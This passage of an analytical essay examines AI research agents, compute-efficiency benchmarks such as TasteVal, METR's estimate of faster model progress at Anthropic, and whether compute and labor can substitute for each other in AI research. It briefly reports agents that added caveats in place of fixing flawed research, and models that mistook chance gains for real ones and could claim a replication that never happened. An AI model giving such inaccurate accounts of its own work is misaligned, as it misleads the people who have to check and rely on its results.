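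The agents did all the engineering without help. They also proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own, but rejected them after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, though not for lack of money, since they finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. When other AI systems repeatedly pointed out flaws in the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

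The reviewers may have been harsher because they knew that AI had written the papers, and two papers are a small sample. But Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports a similar result from November. Five models had 12 hours and access to H100s for each of 25 research challenges. They had to devise their own experiments and measures of success, and all five fell below the target.

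Agents do better when they can quickly get a reliable score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently models use compute when they have such a score, using eight new tasks in areas such as choosing pre-training data and fine-tuning models. The model being tested only describes experiments in words, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single H100 for up to 40 chip-hours. This separates the choice of experiments from programming skill. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and compared each model with the best human attempt at each task.

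If an expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a given score and a model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of two. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. For the best models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months relative to the experts' results, with no sign of acceleration. The multiplier also describes time on one chip, so a multiplier of two means that the work takes half as long, not that it needs half as many chips. And real research rarely has such a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although a drop of that size could be chance with so few tasks.

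They also checked 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas and found that every component already existed in the literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, so 40 chip-hours may be too little to invent something new. A follower mostly needs to adapt and combine known methods anyway.

The models often could not tell a real gain from luck, which is a more serious weakness for replication. The best human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An agent that mistakes luck for a gain can report that it has reproduced a method when it hasn't, so a person has to check its work.

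Even so, a run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The full 40 chip-hours cost $100, which is about 1 percent of the expert's total but about a third of the agent's. As labor gets cheaper, compute makes up a larger share of the cost of research.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

Experiments on one chip may be a poor guide to work at a large company. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied work at Anthropic from the inside. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

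METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but is unsure, and thinks other causes probably contributed in late 2025.

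The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. Other developers therefore haven't necessarily accelerated less.

Most of the evidence that persuaded METR is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted it to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that rivals could use what it has learned about automating research. The way a company organizes its agents is a method, and like other methods it can spread through papers, staff moves and leaks.

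OpenAI's researchers also use GPT-5.6 Sol at every stage of research, including debugging training systems and running experiments, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. OpenAI says training Luna this way saved them several weeks.

### Do agents help followers or leaders?

A shortage of skilled labor has often delayed followers. The lack of ready-made training code for GPT-3, for example, held up EleutherAI much longer than Meta. An agent that writes such code for a few hundred dollars would remove most of that difference. A company that cannot rent Opus 5.5 for this work may run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 on its own chips. Leaders already had plenty of good engineers, so they may gain less from these agents.

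But in the first example of the lag formula, cutting the delay in learning methods from six months to one would shorten the follower's lag by only about 2.2 months, because most of the lag comes from having less compute.

Leading developers can run many more agents than other developers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and related infrastructure between July and September 2026. Some of that pays for research agents and their experiments. Running agents for longer may also improve their work. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results, it used experimental compute 1.38 times as efficiently but cost 53 percent more. The interval around the 1.38 figure runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so efficiency may not have improved.

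Leading developers also have better agents. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that the acceleration at Anthropic is clearest when its unreleased models are included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Prime Intellect found large differences between models at every stage of research, from choosing experiments to interpreting noisy results.

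Having an older model could put a follower at a severe disadvantage or quite a small one, depending on which trend applies. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview six weeks before any outside organization did. At the three-month doubling time in TasteVal, a six-week lead would let them get 1.4 times as much from each hour of experiments. A follower whose best agent is six months behind would get a quarter as much as the leader, and if it also had a tenth of the leader's compute for experiments, its disadvantage would be 40-fold. On the slower trend in the quality of final results, the same six months would put it behind by a factor of only 1.3.

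### Can labor replace compute?

Much of the disagreement is over the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, which measures how easily a developer can use more of one in place of the other. A follower with few chips and many agents can do nearly as much research as the leader if careful thought can replace most experiments, but if every idea needs a large test, extra agents will spend most of their time waiting for chips.

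Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics. Research effort F depends on research compute K and labor L:

F = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight given to compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. The two are substitutes when σ is above one and complements when it is below one, in which case a shortage of either holds back research no matter how much there is of the other.

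Suppose γ is one half and the leader has ten times the follower's compute. The table shows the ratio of the leader's research effort to the follower's for two illustrative values of σ.

| Labor | Leader's advantage if σ = 0.5 | Leader's advantage if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both have the same amount | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Agents increase both developers' labor tenfold | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| Agents increase only the leader's labor tenfold | 10 | 10 |

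In the second row, both developers have equal access to agents, which narrow the gap if labor can replace compute and widen it otherwise. In the third row, the follower has a tenth as much of both inputs, so it has a tenth of the research effort whatever the elasticity. Because agents run on chips, a follower with a tenth of the compute could easily end up in that position. Agents narrow the gap only if labor substitutes well for compute and the follower has a larger share of the agents than of the chips.

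Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose over that period while compute became much cheaper. If labor and compute are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. The relationship they fitted was

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. They obtained a σ of 2.58. At that value, a doubling of wages relative to the price of compute leads companies to use about six times as much compute per employee. This is strong substitution.

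Their other version measures compute by how many experiments of nearly frontier size it can run. Training runs have grown so quickly that such an experiment has become more expensive even though each operation costs less. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

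The data are too weak to settle the matter. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most of the companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption also fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run, which the second version is supposed to track. The headcounts include staff who do no research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive and suggests that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

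The second version is probably closer to the truth for a leader, which has to know whether a method works in the largest models. A follower copying an established method trains smaller models, so its tests can be smaller, and the leader has already shown that the method works at scale. Labor may therefore replace compute more easily in copying methods than in discovering them. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic removed that part of the analysis from the public version.

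Recent lags offer a rough check on who has benefited so far. Suppose a follower was seven months behind in October 2025, the average for Chinese models, and only the leader then doubled its pace. The lag would have stayed at seven months until May 2026, because the follower would have needed until then to reach the leader's October level. It would have grown to eight months by July and nine and a half by October. If both had doubled their pace, the lag would have fallen to three and a half months by early 2026 and stayed there.

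Kimi K3 trailed by about five months on the ECI in July, and GLM-5.3 by six to seven months on the cybersecurity version in October. Both lags fall between the two predictions, so Chinese developers probably sped up too, though perhaps by less than Anthropic. Distillation and benchmark tuning may have helped them. The lags also exclude the unreleased models counted in METR's estimate.
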